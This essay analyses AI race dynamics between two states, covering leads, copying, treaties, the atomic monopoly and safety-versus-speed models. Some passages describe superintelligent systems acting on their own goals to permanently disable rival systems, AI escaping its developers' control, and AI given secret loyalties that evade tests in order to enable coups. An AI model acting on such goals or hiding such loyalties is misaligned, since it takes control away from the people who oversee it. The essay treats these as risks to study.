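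Defences against copying are improving. ChinaTalk reports that, by Anthropic's early estimate, hiding its models' full reasoning and detecting suspicious requests cut the data that copiers collect by 90–99%. But a model that writes software must still show users the code, so copiers can test whether it works and train their own models on it.

Copying can keep B close to A but can hardly put it ahead. Epoch AI distinguishes three ways developers with few chips can keep up: finding better methods faster than the leaders, reproducing the leaders' methods, and learning from the leaders' models. Only the first could let them overtake the leaders. China has many chances to find better methods. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of capable Chinese ones. A could not stop such a rival just by disabling its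 best laboratory.

### The case that the race has no finish line

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) think the advantages of being first are small and temporary. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but they see no comparable end to competition in AI. A country can be ahead this year and behind the next. To win for good, it would have to conquer its rival, destroy the rival's ability to do AI research and monitor it continually, or threaten it with annihilation. Arbel and Tokson want politicians who talk about winning to admit this, because few voters would take "winning" to mean a war of domination.

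They also argue that a leader who speeds up can cause its rivals to speed up too. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first model to spend extra computing time on reasoning before it answered. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release showed everyone that the approach worked. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which used the same approach. Before o1, the American lead had rested largely on chips, data and money. Afterwards the contest depended more on algorithms, where Chinese developers could innovate.

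In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI then used it to overtake Google. Spies could spread ideas even faster, since AI companies are easier to break into than nuclear weapons laboratories.

Some technologies spread less easily. Arbel and Tokson mention stealth aircraft and the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to make advanced chips, where leaders have stayed ahead for decades. They think AI advances spread more easily, through papers, public access to models and researchers who change jobs. But the largest AI systems run on advanced chips, which take manufacturing skill that is hard to copy, so B could know everything A knows about algorithms and still lack the hardware to use it.

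Arbel and Tokson doubt that AI systems that improve themselves would give the first side to build them a lasting lead. Returns to research usually diminish, and models improve by roughly equal steps each time their computing power is multiplied by the same factor. Hardware, factories and electricity would also limit progress, and China may be better placed to expand some of these. They expect the other side to catch up soon after its own systems start to improve themselves, unless that improvement is exponential.

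The table of leads partly supports this view, because A's advantage shrinks when progress slows. It also makes the R1 example less reassuring. A four-month delay in copying leaves B with half of A's capability if capability doubles every four months, but only a sixteenth if it doubles every month. Whether that gap matters depends on what A can do with its advantage before B catches up.

Markets may not entrench the leader either. Many users switch between models according to price and convenience, and the top companies on the leaderboards often change places. This gives Chinese developers, who have had to economise on computing power, a chance to compete on cost. Arbel and Tokson accept that there are strong arguments on both sides and that AI companies might still find ways to keep their customers. Sytsma's model does not depend on a monopoly, since A can extend its lead just by growing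 faster and investing the proceeds.

They point out that many of China's nuclear systems do not connect to computer networks, so even very advanced AI might be unable to disable them. They concede that a superintelligence could bring enormous strategic advantages, perhaps including some that people cannot imagine. Their doubts about lasting control are therefore much stronger for AI that resembles today's than for superintelligence. They object to racing for superintelligence because nobody knows how to make it safe.

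### One superintelligence or many

If AI systems come to act on their own goals, the powers that compete for the future might be the systems themselves. Philosophers call the question of whether one superintelligence or several would survive the polarity problem. The lag-attack-defence model addresses it by comparing three lengths of time. A's system appears first and wants to disable every possible rival for good, which takes some time to prepare. B's system appears after a lag and then needs time to prepare a defence. A's system ends up alone if

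attack time < lag + defence time.

Suppose an attack takes six months to prepare and a defence takes four. If B's system is one month behind, its defence is ready after five months and both systems survive. If it is three months behind, its defence would take seven months, and A's system attacks first. When a defence takes longer to prepare than an attack, B's system does not survive even if it is only slightly behind. How fast the systems first grow powerful doesn't matter if it is the same for both, because slower growth delays the attack and the defence equally.

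B's nuclear forces already defend it before either system appears, so B's lag is dangerous only if A's system can find an attack that those forces would neither deter nor survive.

The model assumes that A's system knows it is first, wants to attack and can permanently disable any undefended rival. The systems might instead make an agreement that neither could break. Several superintelligences would then exist, but together they would act much like one.

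Some argue that people would be safer with many advanced AI systems than with one. Suppose each new system has a 10% chance of sharing human values. If a single system gains lasting control, humanity has a 10% chance of a good outcome. If 100 systems survive, about ten would share those values and might form alliances to protect humanity.

Having several superintelligences is safer than having one only if their values are largely independent. Developers who use similar training methods may all make the same mistake, in which case 100 systems could be no safer than one. A long conflict between the systems might also destroy humanity as a bystander, so the case for having several is strongest if such conflict is rare.

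### A short lead in space

On Earth, A's advantage shrinks as progress slows, but expansion into space might preserve it. The Sun gives out about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, and people use almost none of the rest. Suppose A and B can both build machines that collect this energy and copy themselves, and that the number of machines doubles every three months. If A starts a year before B, it has 16 times as many machines as B for as long as both keep growing. When no free sunlight is left, A holds about 94% of it. Growth then stops and B has nowhere left to expand, so A's one-year lead has become a permanent 16-to-1 advantage, even if A never attacked anyone.

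The argument depends on B leaving A alone while A still has few machines. B could attack the launch sites or the first factories in orbit with missiles it already has. It might also steal the designs and start a month after A instead of a year, leaving A with only about 56%. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids states from claiming territory in space, though A might ignore it if nobody could enforce it.

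A head start matters less over longer distances. Assadi argues that whoever reaches a distant region first may keep it, but the first to arrive need not be the first to leave. On a journey of a million years, B could make up for leaving a year late by travelling just over 0.0001% faster. A one-year lead could therefore decide who owns most of the solar system but have little effect on who reaches other galaxies first, unless A used its control of the solar system to stop B from leaving.

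Even in the example where A takes 94% of the sunlight, B would have more than 100 million times as much as now reaches Earth. If a secure defence takes a fixed amount of resources, B could easily build one, and A would not control B. If B instead has to match a substantial fraction of A's forces, its resources would not protect it.

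## What a leading state could do with its advantage, and whether it would choose well

Suppose A's lead is large enough to limit what B can do. The lead alone does not prevent a hostile future, because B will probably reach mature technology eventually if A does nothing. A could use the lead to make its own AI safe, or offer B a share of the benefits in return for limits on B's AI. It could also deny B the technology, disarm B, or set up a government over both. Most people who want a democracy to lead have some combination of these in mind.

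### The case for a democratic lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's far better technology was against Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than ten years. In the Gulf War, the coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000. But Iraq had no nuclear weapons, and the coalition only had to drive Iraq's army out of Kuwait.

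Aschenbrenner especially fears what a dictator could do with superintelligence. Past dictators needed soldiers and police who might refuse an order, but robots that obey a single ruler would never refuse. He says he does not know what the right values are. He prefers democracies because he trusts institutions that let people disagree, experiment and correct their mistakes.

Aschenbrenner's plan depends on the size of the lead. A two-month lead would leave the United States no time to slow down for safety, while a two-year lead would let it stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion if it needed to. Once it was clearly going to win, the United States would offer to leave China and other rivals alone and share the peaceful benefits with them if they accepted limits on their own AI. In the next chapter, *IV. The Project*, he predicts that the American government will be running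 the effort by 2027 or 2028, with Congress spending trillions of dollars and the leading laboratories merging more or less voluntarily.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed something similar, which he called an "entente strategy", in his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). As Mateusz recounts, Amodei wanted a coalition of democracies to gain "robust military superiority" and share the benefits of AI with more and more countries in exchange for their support. He hoped the remaining rivals would eventually be better off joining than competing.

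The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission put its proposed AGI programme first among ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress*, which all 12 members approved. They wanted Congress to fund multi-year contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defence secretary to give the programme's supplies the "DX" rating, which puts orders ahead of almost everything else. The recommendation names American leadership as the goal but contains no plan for using it. Garrison Lovely, the journalist behind The Obsolete Newsletter, called the evidence for the proposal "threadbare". Mateusz adds that an American race might prompt China to start the programme that the Commission wanted to beat.

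Since 2024, Aschenbrenner's forecasts about computing and energy have held up better than those about political coalitions, according to Dubach's review, *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*. Aschenbrenner expected tighter security, but the United States loosened its chip controls. Some of his dates for the government project have not yet passed, however. He also has money at stake, since he launched an AGI investment fund alongside the essays, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

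In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), a sequel about the dangers of AI, Amodei wrote that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough to wield such power. Axios quoted the passage in *Behind the Curtain* (2026). In September 2026 he called for the industry to pace its progress. The Commission has put more emphasis on data. In August 2026 its vice-chair, Michael Kuiken, called a national data strategy "our most important recommendation", as the Chinese news site 观察者网 reported in *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷：中国占尽优势，咱也得搞* (2026).

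Critics doubt that the strategy would serve even American interests. In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, the physicist Max Tegmark argues that both sides would lose if either built a superintelligence that nobody could control. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the EA Forum, objects that Aschenbrenner hardly considers a pause and is too pessimistic about international cooperation.

### What A could do with its lead

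A's simplest choice is to slow down. If capability doubles every four months and A is 12 months ahead, a six-month pause that B does not match cuts A's advantage from eightfold to about 2.8-fold. A could also slow down without stopping. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) suggests that a leading country could keep people involved in decisions about AI research. It could also choose not to pool its companies' chips, since pooling would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. The extra time reduces the risk that A loses control of its own AI. B could still become a mature enemy later, so A would have to use the rest of its lead for something else.

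A could use its lead to offer B a share of the future in return for stopping. Suppose the future is worth 100 in total, the loser of the race gets nothing, and B thinks it has a 20% chance of winning. Racing is then worth 20 to B. B should accept an offer of 25 if it is certain that A will keep its word. If B thinks there is only a 60% chance of that, the offer is worth 15 and B should keep racing. A would then have to offer more than 33 to change B's mind.

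A may lose little by doing this. Forethought points out that 80% of a very large pie is much better than an 80% chance of the whole pie. Both give 80% of the pie on average, but a country that already has nearly everything it wants would gain little from the last fifth.

The timing of the offer matters as much as its size. Aschenbrenner would make the offer when B can already see that it is going to lose. B would then settle for very little, but it would also have the strongest reason to attack while it still could, and the least ability to punish A for breaking the deal. A would have to offer more if it acted earlier, but B would have better grounds to believe the offer.

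Denial is closest to current American policy. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*, the Commission's 2026 report attributes the gap in computing power mainly to export restrictions. The Commission also found that Chinese companies were using Nvidia chips remotely, through data centres in countries such as Malaysia, and the Commerce Department has issued a rule to block this. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a push in Congress for stricter controls.

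Denial alone would prevent adversarial maturity only if A maintained its controls indefinitely. If B had a 10% chance each year of getting around the controls, they would have only about a 4% chance of lasting 30 years. Denial is therefore more useful for buying time to reach a settlement than for replacing one. It may also make a settlement harder to reach, because B's leaders will remember that A tried to keep their country poor.

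Disarming B would remove it as a rival instead of only delaying it. Aschenbrenner imagines sensors that find every submarine, mouse-sized drones that sabotage missiles, and factories that build thousands of interceptors for each remaining missile. Even with such tools, an attack would have to be almost perfect.

Destroying B's weapons would also not give A control of the country. Mateusz lists Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq as places where the United States was far stronger than its opponents but still failed to get the government it wanted. Unless B's people accepted the result, A would have to watch their laboratories and factories forever, which would be close to ruling them.

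A could also try to put both countries under a common order. In *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance*, Jebari and Adler (2025) discuss institutions that would settle disputes between states, make war between them much less likely and help them cooperate. Either a world state or a voluntary union could do this. The political scientist Daniel Deudney, whose work they review, opposes a world state and wants a system in which nobody can use the most destructive weapons unless several separate authorities agree. Under such a system, A would have to give others a veto over the use of its most destructive weapons.

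An order that A imposed might be unstable. Jebari and Adler describe Alexander Wendt's theory that peoples want recognition as equals and will fight for it, which makes a hierarchy hard to maintain. Wendt expects this struggle to produce a world state in about 200 years. But AI may weaken his argument, because a ruler with machine police and total surveillance could hold down an unwilling population much more easily than any past empire.

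### How the first AGI project could become a world government

The governing board of an AI project might end up ruling the world without having planned to. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) starts from the fact that every developer of advanced AI must decide whose instructions the AI will follow and what principles it will apply when those instructions are unclear. The obvious arrangement is to give the project's board the final word and let it amend the principles. If the AI then sped up AI research so much that the project soon had superintelligence and nobody else did, the board would control systems that could do almost all economic work, build an army, disarm other states and stop competing projects. The board alone would decide whether to give this power away, for example by publishing the model or handing it to elected leaders.

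This outcome requires AI progress that is very fast, continues for a long time and does not depend on outside suppliers. Forethought considers an intelligence explosion fairly likely but does not know whether it would have all three features. If the need for chips or experiments slows progress, rivals will have time to respond, as they often do in Sytsma's model, and A will be a powerful state rather than a world government.

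A company is the least likely kind of project to end up ruling the world, because its own government can watch it and take it over by force. No higher authority can do this to a government, although other countries could threaten it with war or withhold chipmaking equipment. An alliance of governments would be even harder to stop, since it could include the whole chip supply chain and would face fewer enemies. An alliance project might therefore be the safest to begin with, but it would be the hardest for outsiders to correct if it went wrong.

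In this scenario, how the project is governed matters more than which country runs it. Suppose A is a democracy, but its AI obeys whoever chairs the project's board. The chair could soon ignore A's parliament, courts and voters, and A's long democratic history would no longer protect anyone. Forethought therefore thinks the possibility of a world government strengthens the case for several features of such a project. It holds these conclusions weakly, and other considerations might outweigh them.

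Forethought wants governments rather than companies to run the project, because corporate boards were not designed to hold political power. It also wants several governments to share control, so that if one becomes authoritarian, the others can resist. It would limit membership to democracies, partly because the United States would be unlikely to give up so much power to the whole world. Forethought also argues that replacing one ruler with 100 million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while extending representation from hundreds of millions to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten.

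That comparison is a weak argument for excluding most of humanity. People outside the coalition might not care that their exclusion looks small when measured in multiples, and they would have reason to resist a government that gave them no vote. Forethought accepts that fear of a world government could drive outsiders to steal models, cut corners on safety or attack. It proposes offering them large benefits and credible guarantees of their sovereignty, but it is reluctant to give authoritarian states much formal power.

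Voting would need unusual rules. If each country had one vote, about 100 small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. If each person had one vote, a country could take over by creating more people. Suppose three members have 300 million, 150 million and 50 million citizens, and the smallest starts creating digital citizens with voting rights. After its population doubles four times, it has 800 million citizens and outvotes the other two combined.

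Forethought proposes giving each country a fixed share of votes, roughly in proportion to its starting population. The smallest country would keep 10% of the votes even after its share of the population had risen to 64%. Forethought admits that fixed shares could become very unfair over time.

Partly for this reason, the proposal calls for the first arrangement to expire. Its model is Intelsat, an international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. The members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate permanent ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. The temporary terms helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. An AI project would be harder to renegotiate, because the member that controlled the systems when the agreement expired could refuse to give anything up. An expiry date therefore helps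 only if no member can keep the systems running without the others.

### Whether the leader would choose well

The leading state may be a democracy when the race begins but not when it ends. Forethought's summary of *AI-Enabled Coups*, by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Officials could build military AI that obeys a leader personally instead of the law. Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty that tests fail to find. Or a few people could keep exclusive access to the AI that is best at strategy, hacking or designing weapons.

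Aschenbrenner recognises part of this danger. He thinks the head of a private AI company might be able to overthrow the American government, so he wants the government in charge, because its courts, laws and constitution have worked for centuries. But one of the checks he relies on is that generals may refuse illegal orders, and machine soldiers that always obeyed would remove this check in a democracy as well as a dictatorship.

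Citizens could lose their bargaining power even without a coup. Forethought warns that a democracy may turn autocratic when its economy and army no longer need people. Today A's government depends on workers who pay taxes and soldiers who fight, and both can cause serious trouble if it mistreats them. If machines did all the work, a general strike would stop nothing, and A's leaders could cancel an election without losing revenue. Voters would keep their rights only if the law still bound the people who controlled the machines.

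Honest leaders can also be wrong. Making the moral views of the most democratic states of 1800 permanent would have preserved slavery in many places and kept almost all women from voting. A's leaders may be making comparable mistakes about animals, digital minds or future people. Forethought notes that neither a coalition of democracies nor a global democracy would represent most of the beings whose interests matter, because most of them do not exist yet. Aschenbrenner's uncertainty about values is a good reason to avoid making permanent decisions during a race. But he also writes that anyone with superintelligence would find it hard to resist imposing a grand plan.

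Haste would make such mistakes more likely. Aschenbrenner describes a year in which the situation changes every week. A's safety tests give ambiguous results, and its leaders must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. Spies then report that B has stolen A's model and is racing ahead. He isn't confident that a government project would handle such decisions competently, though he trusts start-ups even less.

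He also expects officials to move slowly until the last moment. In the early days of American atomic research, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for funding and received only $6,000. If officials take over an AI project at the height of an intelligence explosion, they may have only weeks to settle questions that a constitutional convention would debate for months.

B must also consider that A could break its promises once it was strong enough to do so without risk. By then A may have different leaders, and its voters may see no reason to keep the promises. A could be sincere throughout and still be unable to convince B.

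### Checks built in before the lead exists

All these problems are easier to address before A has a decisive lead, because the people who would have to accept limits do not yet know whether they will hold power. A could require its AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup. Forethought also proposes tests for hidden loyalties and security rules that restrict even senior executives. Several companies could supply the army's AI, so that one corrupt developer could not control all of it. Several branches of government could oversee the project, and ordinary citizens could have AI advisers as capable as those of their leaders.

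Some of these measures would barely reduce A's lead. Aschenbrenner, for example, would have the Senate confirm the project's key officials, and he notes that even the vice-president did not know about the Manhattan Project. Other measures would reduce the lead more, because a search for hidden loyalties takes time and a wide circle of overseers gives spies more targets. The checks are therefore most likely to survive if A has a comfortable lead. In a close race, people will tell A's leaders that each check helps B.

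Allies can also act as a check. Suppose three democracies must decide by majority vote, and each has a 10% chance of becoming autocratic over the next 20 years. If these chances are independent, autocracies have about a 3% chance of gaining a majority, compared with 10% if one country decides alone. The chances would not be fully independent, since the same technology would weaken voters and strengthen leaders in all three. Requiring unanimity would protect better against abuse, but a single government could then block an urgent safety measure.

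Voting rights give allies little power if one of them controls the AI systems, so Forethought looks for leverage that does not depend on the leader keeping its promises. Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands hold essential parts of the chip supply chain, and new chip factories take a long time to build. During the early part of an intelligence explosion, these countries could slow a leader that ignored them. They could strengthen their position by building more data centres and factories of their own. This leverage disappears once the leader can produce everything itself, so its allies would have to use it to gain control over the AI systems before then.

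### The atomic monopoly, 1945–1949

The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from its first test in July 1945 until the Soviet Union's in August 1949. In that time, it considered or tried several of A's options.

In March 1946, a group of American advisers under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would control uranium and run every plant capable of making material for bombs. They thought that if states ran these plants themselves, inspectors could not be sure of catching one that diverted material to weapons. The financier Bernard Baruch presented a tougher version to the United Nations in June. Under the Baruch Plan, violators would be punished, and no state could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system of control was working.

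The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a plan in the opposite order. States would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and only then settle questions of control. The veto would remain. Each side's plan left the other with the greater risk. Under Baruch's, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign inspectors and stopped its own bomb project while the Americans still had bombs. The Americans would have had to disarm under Gromyko's plan with no reliable way to check for a secret Soviet programme. The UN's atomic energy commission approved the American plan in December 1946 by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet opposition then blocked it in the Security Council.

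Better American terms might not have changed the result. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, months before anyone made an offer, and he may have wanted a bomb whatever the terms. But the United States did little to reassure him. It exploded two bombs in tests at Bikini Atoll in July 1946, during the negotiations.

Several prominent people wanted to use the US atomic monopoly coercively. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the Manhattan Project, wrote in January 1946 that if the United States were ruthlessly realistic, it would destroy the atomic plants of any country that was not a firm ally. The philosopher Bertrand Russell argued that the West should threaten the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. According to Jebari and Adler, the writer James Burnham thought in 1947 that atomic weapons would lead either to the destruction of civilisation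 or to a world empire with a monopoly on them. Neither has happened in the nearly 80 years since.

President Truman's government did not follow this advice, partly because of moral objections and a public tired of war. Coercion would also have been difficult. The United States had about nine bombs in 1946, 13 in 1947 and 50 in 1948, and the Soviet army could have responded by overrunning much of western Europe. In May 1949, a committee of American officers estimated that a plan to bomb 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30–40% without forcing a surrender. The United States had also been unable to prevent Stalin from blockading West Berlin in 1948, despite its nuclear monopoly.

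The American nuclear monopoly ended much sooner than American intelligence expected. In July 1949, the CIA thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for a Soviet bomb. The Soviet Union tested one the following month, a close copy of an American design that its spies had obtained.

America's allies fared little better than its rivals under the monopoly. Aschenbrenner's model for sharing power among democracies is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their atomic work and promised not to use the bomb against others without each other's consent. But in 1946 Congress ended most of the cooperation with a law whose drafters mostly did not know of the agreement. Britain, short of money, gave up its right of consent in January 1948 and went on to build its own bomb. Even a close wartime ally could not hold the United States to a secret promise, so B would be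 unwise to rely on one, and A's allies would need some control over the AI itself.

The failure of the Baruch Plan is also relevant to A and B, because a leader that offers to share control only after its rival has disarmed is asking for trust that the rival does not have. A and B could try to avoid this by making small, matching concessions, so that neither had to give up much before the other did.

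American restraint in the 1940s is weaker evidence about what A would do. Truman would have had to kill millions of people for an uncertain result. If A's AI could disarm B without bloodshed, as Forethought thinks it might, A's leaders would be much more tempted to act. B already has nuclear weapons, which the Soviet Union lacked in 1946, so threatening its independence could be far more dangerous.

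An atomic bomb also could not help its owner invent a better one. Once the Soviet Union had enough bombs to destroy American cities, a larger American stockpile gave no comparable power over it. AI may improve itself, so B could copy A's model from last year and still be far behind. But a model is much easier to copy than a plutonium plant.

Another difference is that Truman's monopoly on atomic bombs gave him hardly any new power over Americans, whereas A's leaders could use AI to read private letters, replace disobedient officials and run the economy without its workers.

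## How racing changes the risk of losing control of AI

A lead is useless to A if A loses control of its own systems before it can use that lead. Racing increases this risk because a developer in a hurry skips precautions, but it can also reduce the risk by putting a developer far enough ahead of its rivals that it has time to take them. Whether A can race first and slow down later therefore depends on how much risk it takes to get its lead and on what B does while A pulls ahead.

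### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) studies this trade-off with a simple mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a fixed capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. Otherwise, the AI causes a disaster, which could be a loss of control, that is equally bad for everyone.

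Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is its enmity towards the rival. A team does not care who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's success.

Leads and safety are measured on the same scale. If dropping every precaution would save a team ten months, a one-month lead is 0.1 and a six-month lead is 0.6.

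Now suppose A is ahead of B by Δ, each knows the other's capability, and A chooses safety *s*. B can overtake A only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − Δ. B would then win, and its AI would work with a probability of about *s* − Δ, which is also B's expected payoff. If B lets A win, A succeeds with probability *s* and B values that success at 1 − *e*. B therefore has no reason to overtake as long as

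*s* × (1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which simplifies to *s* ≤ Δ/*e*.

A chooses the highest safety level it can without losing the race, which is Δ/*e*, capped at 1. The risk of disaster is 1 minus the safety level. With *e* at 0.8, a one-month lead gives A a safety level of 0.125 and an 87.5% risk of disaster, while a six-month lead cuts the risk to 25%.

| A's lead | Risk if *e* = 0.4 | Risk if *e* = 0.8 | Risk if *e* = 1 |
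|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (one month) | 75% | 87.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 (three months) | 25% | 62.5% | 70% |
| 0.6 (six months) | 0% | 25% | 40% |
| 0.8 (eight months) | 0% | 0% | 20% |

These percentages assume that each unit of safety reduces speed by one unit, so they are not forecasts, and the pattern matters more than the exact figures. With a six-month lead for A and *e* at 0.8, B could overtake A only by cutting its safety below 0.15. B would then win the race with an AI that had at least an 85% chance of causing a disaster, which is no better for B than letting a fairly careful A succeed.

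This is the best argument for having a clear leader, and it applies to B as well. When A's lead grows from one month to six, B's expected payoff rises from 0.025 to 0.15, because B gains more from the lower risk of disaster than it loses from A's more certain victory.

### The price of a lead

Armstrong and colleagues give each team its capability at the start, so no team in their model takes risks to get ahead, as A would have to. Suppose *e* is 0.8 and A has a lead of 0.3, which allows a safety level of 0.375. A could instead sprint by skipping tests for a few months, which would carry a 10% risk of disaster but increase its lead to 0.5. Its final safety level would then be 0.625, and its overall chance of avoiding disaster would be 0.9 × 0.625, or about 56%, compared with 37.5% without the sprint, so the sprint would be worth the risk. But if B speeds up too and A's lead grows only to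 0.32, A's overall chance is 36%, slightly worse than if it had never sprinted.

A's safety level is its lead, Δ, divided by B's enmity, *e*, so halving *e* raises it as much as doubling Δ. If A could credibly promise to share the benefits of its AI, B would have less reason to fear losing, and A could take more precautions. A hostile race could instead raise B's enmity enough to outweigh a larger lead. If A's lead grows from 0.4 to 0.5 but B's enmity rises from 0.5 to 1, A's safety level falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

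A lead also improves safety only if somebody knows how to make AI safer. Suppose the best known methods of controlling AI give a safety level of at most 0.6. With *e* at 0.8, A can reach that level with a lead of 0.48, and a larger lead does not reduce the risk below 40%. More time might help researchers find better methods, but the model does not include this. Critics who think that nobody will soon learn to control a superintelligence therefore have little reason to care how far ahead A is.

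The lead that matters is the one over the nearest competitor, even if that competitor is in the same country. If capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 2, and *e* is 1, the average risk with full information is about 42% for two teams and 67% for five, because the top two are usually closer together when there are more teams. A's one-year lead over B may therefore add very little safety if three companies inside A are only a month apart. The companies may be less hostile to one another than A is to B, which would lower the risk. Otherwise, A's government would have to restrain or merge them before the national lead could make much difference to safety. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge.

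*The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a 2026 working paper by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, supports this concern with a model in which firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In the model, splitting the same resources among more firms shifts effort towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely when AGI arrives. In a large enough market, firms race even though each expects reaching AGI to leave it worse off. For example, if firm A expects to lose 10 if it builds AGI first and 15 if firm B does, A will race even though it would prefer that nobody built AGI.

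### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong and colleagues find that a race can become more dangerous when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities, even though such knowledge could keep them from racing against an imagined threat. In their two-team race with capabilities between 0 and 2 and *e* at 1, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability, even its own. The risk rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each knows both.

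A team that knows neither its own capability nor its rival's has an even chance of winning. Giving up a little safety makes it slightly more likely to win but makes any win more dangerous. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, and a weak team usually wins only if its rival is weak too. When both teams know both capabilities, any close race is dangerous, however capable the teams are.

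The order of risk can change when the teams are less hostile. With capabilities between 0 and 1 and *e* at 0.5, the risk is about 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if each also knows the other's. Complete ignorance is still safest. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which methods would work. Developers today can compare themselves much more easily by testing one another's models.

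Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. They add a number, *m*, for how decisive the race is. If A's score is ahead of B's by *d*, A wins with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−*m* × *d*)).

If team A leads by 0.2 in score, it wins about 55% of the time when *m* is 1, 77% when *m* is 6, and 98% when *m* is 20. When *m* is low, luck matters a great deal and skipping precautions hardly improves a team's chances, so both teams stay careful. Both have a strong incentive to cut corners when *m* is high, because even a tiny advantage then settles the race.

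If two states learn that they are far apart in the race, they compete less, but if they learn that they are close, they may give up most of their safety to get ahead. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only in highly decisive races. In one of their examples, with *e* at 0.9, the change comes when *m* is about 6.

They illustrate the effect of decisiveness with the first atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the Americans could predict much better when they would have a bomb, and by 1944 the project was taking 0.4% of American GDP. The Americans carried out the first test even though the physicist Edward Teller and some colleagues still worried that it might ignite the atmosphere, which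 their calculations had shown to be improbable.

Secrecy can also do harm, as it did in the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were producing missiles "like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues think he hoped the Americans would give up the race. The United States could not check the claim and built missiles quickly instead. By 1961 it had 40 and found that the Soviet Union had only four, but the Americans still went on to build more than 1,000 by 1965.

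These cases are weaker evidence about how racing affects safety than about how it affects speed. Building more missiles is different from skipping the tests on each one, and Emery-Xu and colleagues chose the examples to illustrate their model. The atomic bomb is a closer parallel to AI because a single test might have harmed everyone, though the physicists could calculate the danger beforehand. Fear of Germany also drove the American project. Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known the Germans would fail to build one.

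Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider accidents caused by the team that loses the race, since B's systems might escape before A's are ready. If both teams' precautions count equally towards overall safety and neither knows its own capability, each can choose a safety level about 45% lower than before when *e* is 0.9. Each team's caution still hurts its chances of winning as much as before, but has only half the effect on overall safety.

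These results suggest that if advanced AI is as decisive as supporters of racing believe, telling B that it is only a month behind A could make both sides more reckless. Yet A and B can hardly check an agreement to slow down without learning something about each other's progress. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

### When a laggard gambles

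In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a bigger lead never makes a disaster more likely. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe reach a less reassuring result in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), where states can deploy a dangerous technology now or wait until they have learned how to reduce the risks. If the rivals are only moderately hostile, or the laggard is far behind, the laggard waits. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly capable, it may risk deploying technology that it does not yet understand.

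Suppose B can deploy an immature system now, with a 40% chance of winning and a 30% chance of a disaster that harms everyone. In the other 30% of cases the system fails harmlessly, and A goes on to win safely. B again values its own victory at 1, A's at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0. Deploying is worth 0.4 + 0.3 × (1 − *e*) to B, and waiting is worth 1 − *e*. If *e* is 0.3, B does better to wait, since waiting is worth 0.70 and deploying 0.61. If *e* is 0.8, B does better to deploy despite the risk of disaster, since deploying is worth 0.46 and waiting only 0.20.

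If B were so much further behind that its chance of winning was only 5%, it would wait even with *e* at 0.8. If B caught up, it would still deploy, but it might have learned to deploy an equally powerful system with only a 5% chance of disaster, which would make the danger much smaller. The risk from B can therefore rise before it falls as A's lead grows from nothing.

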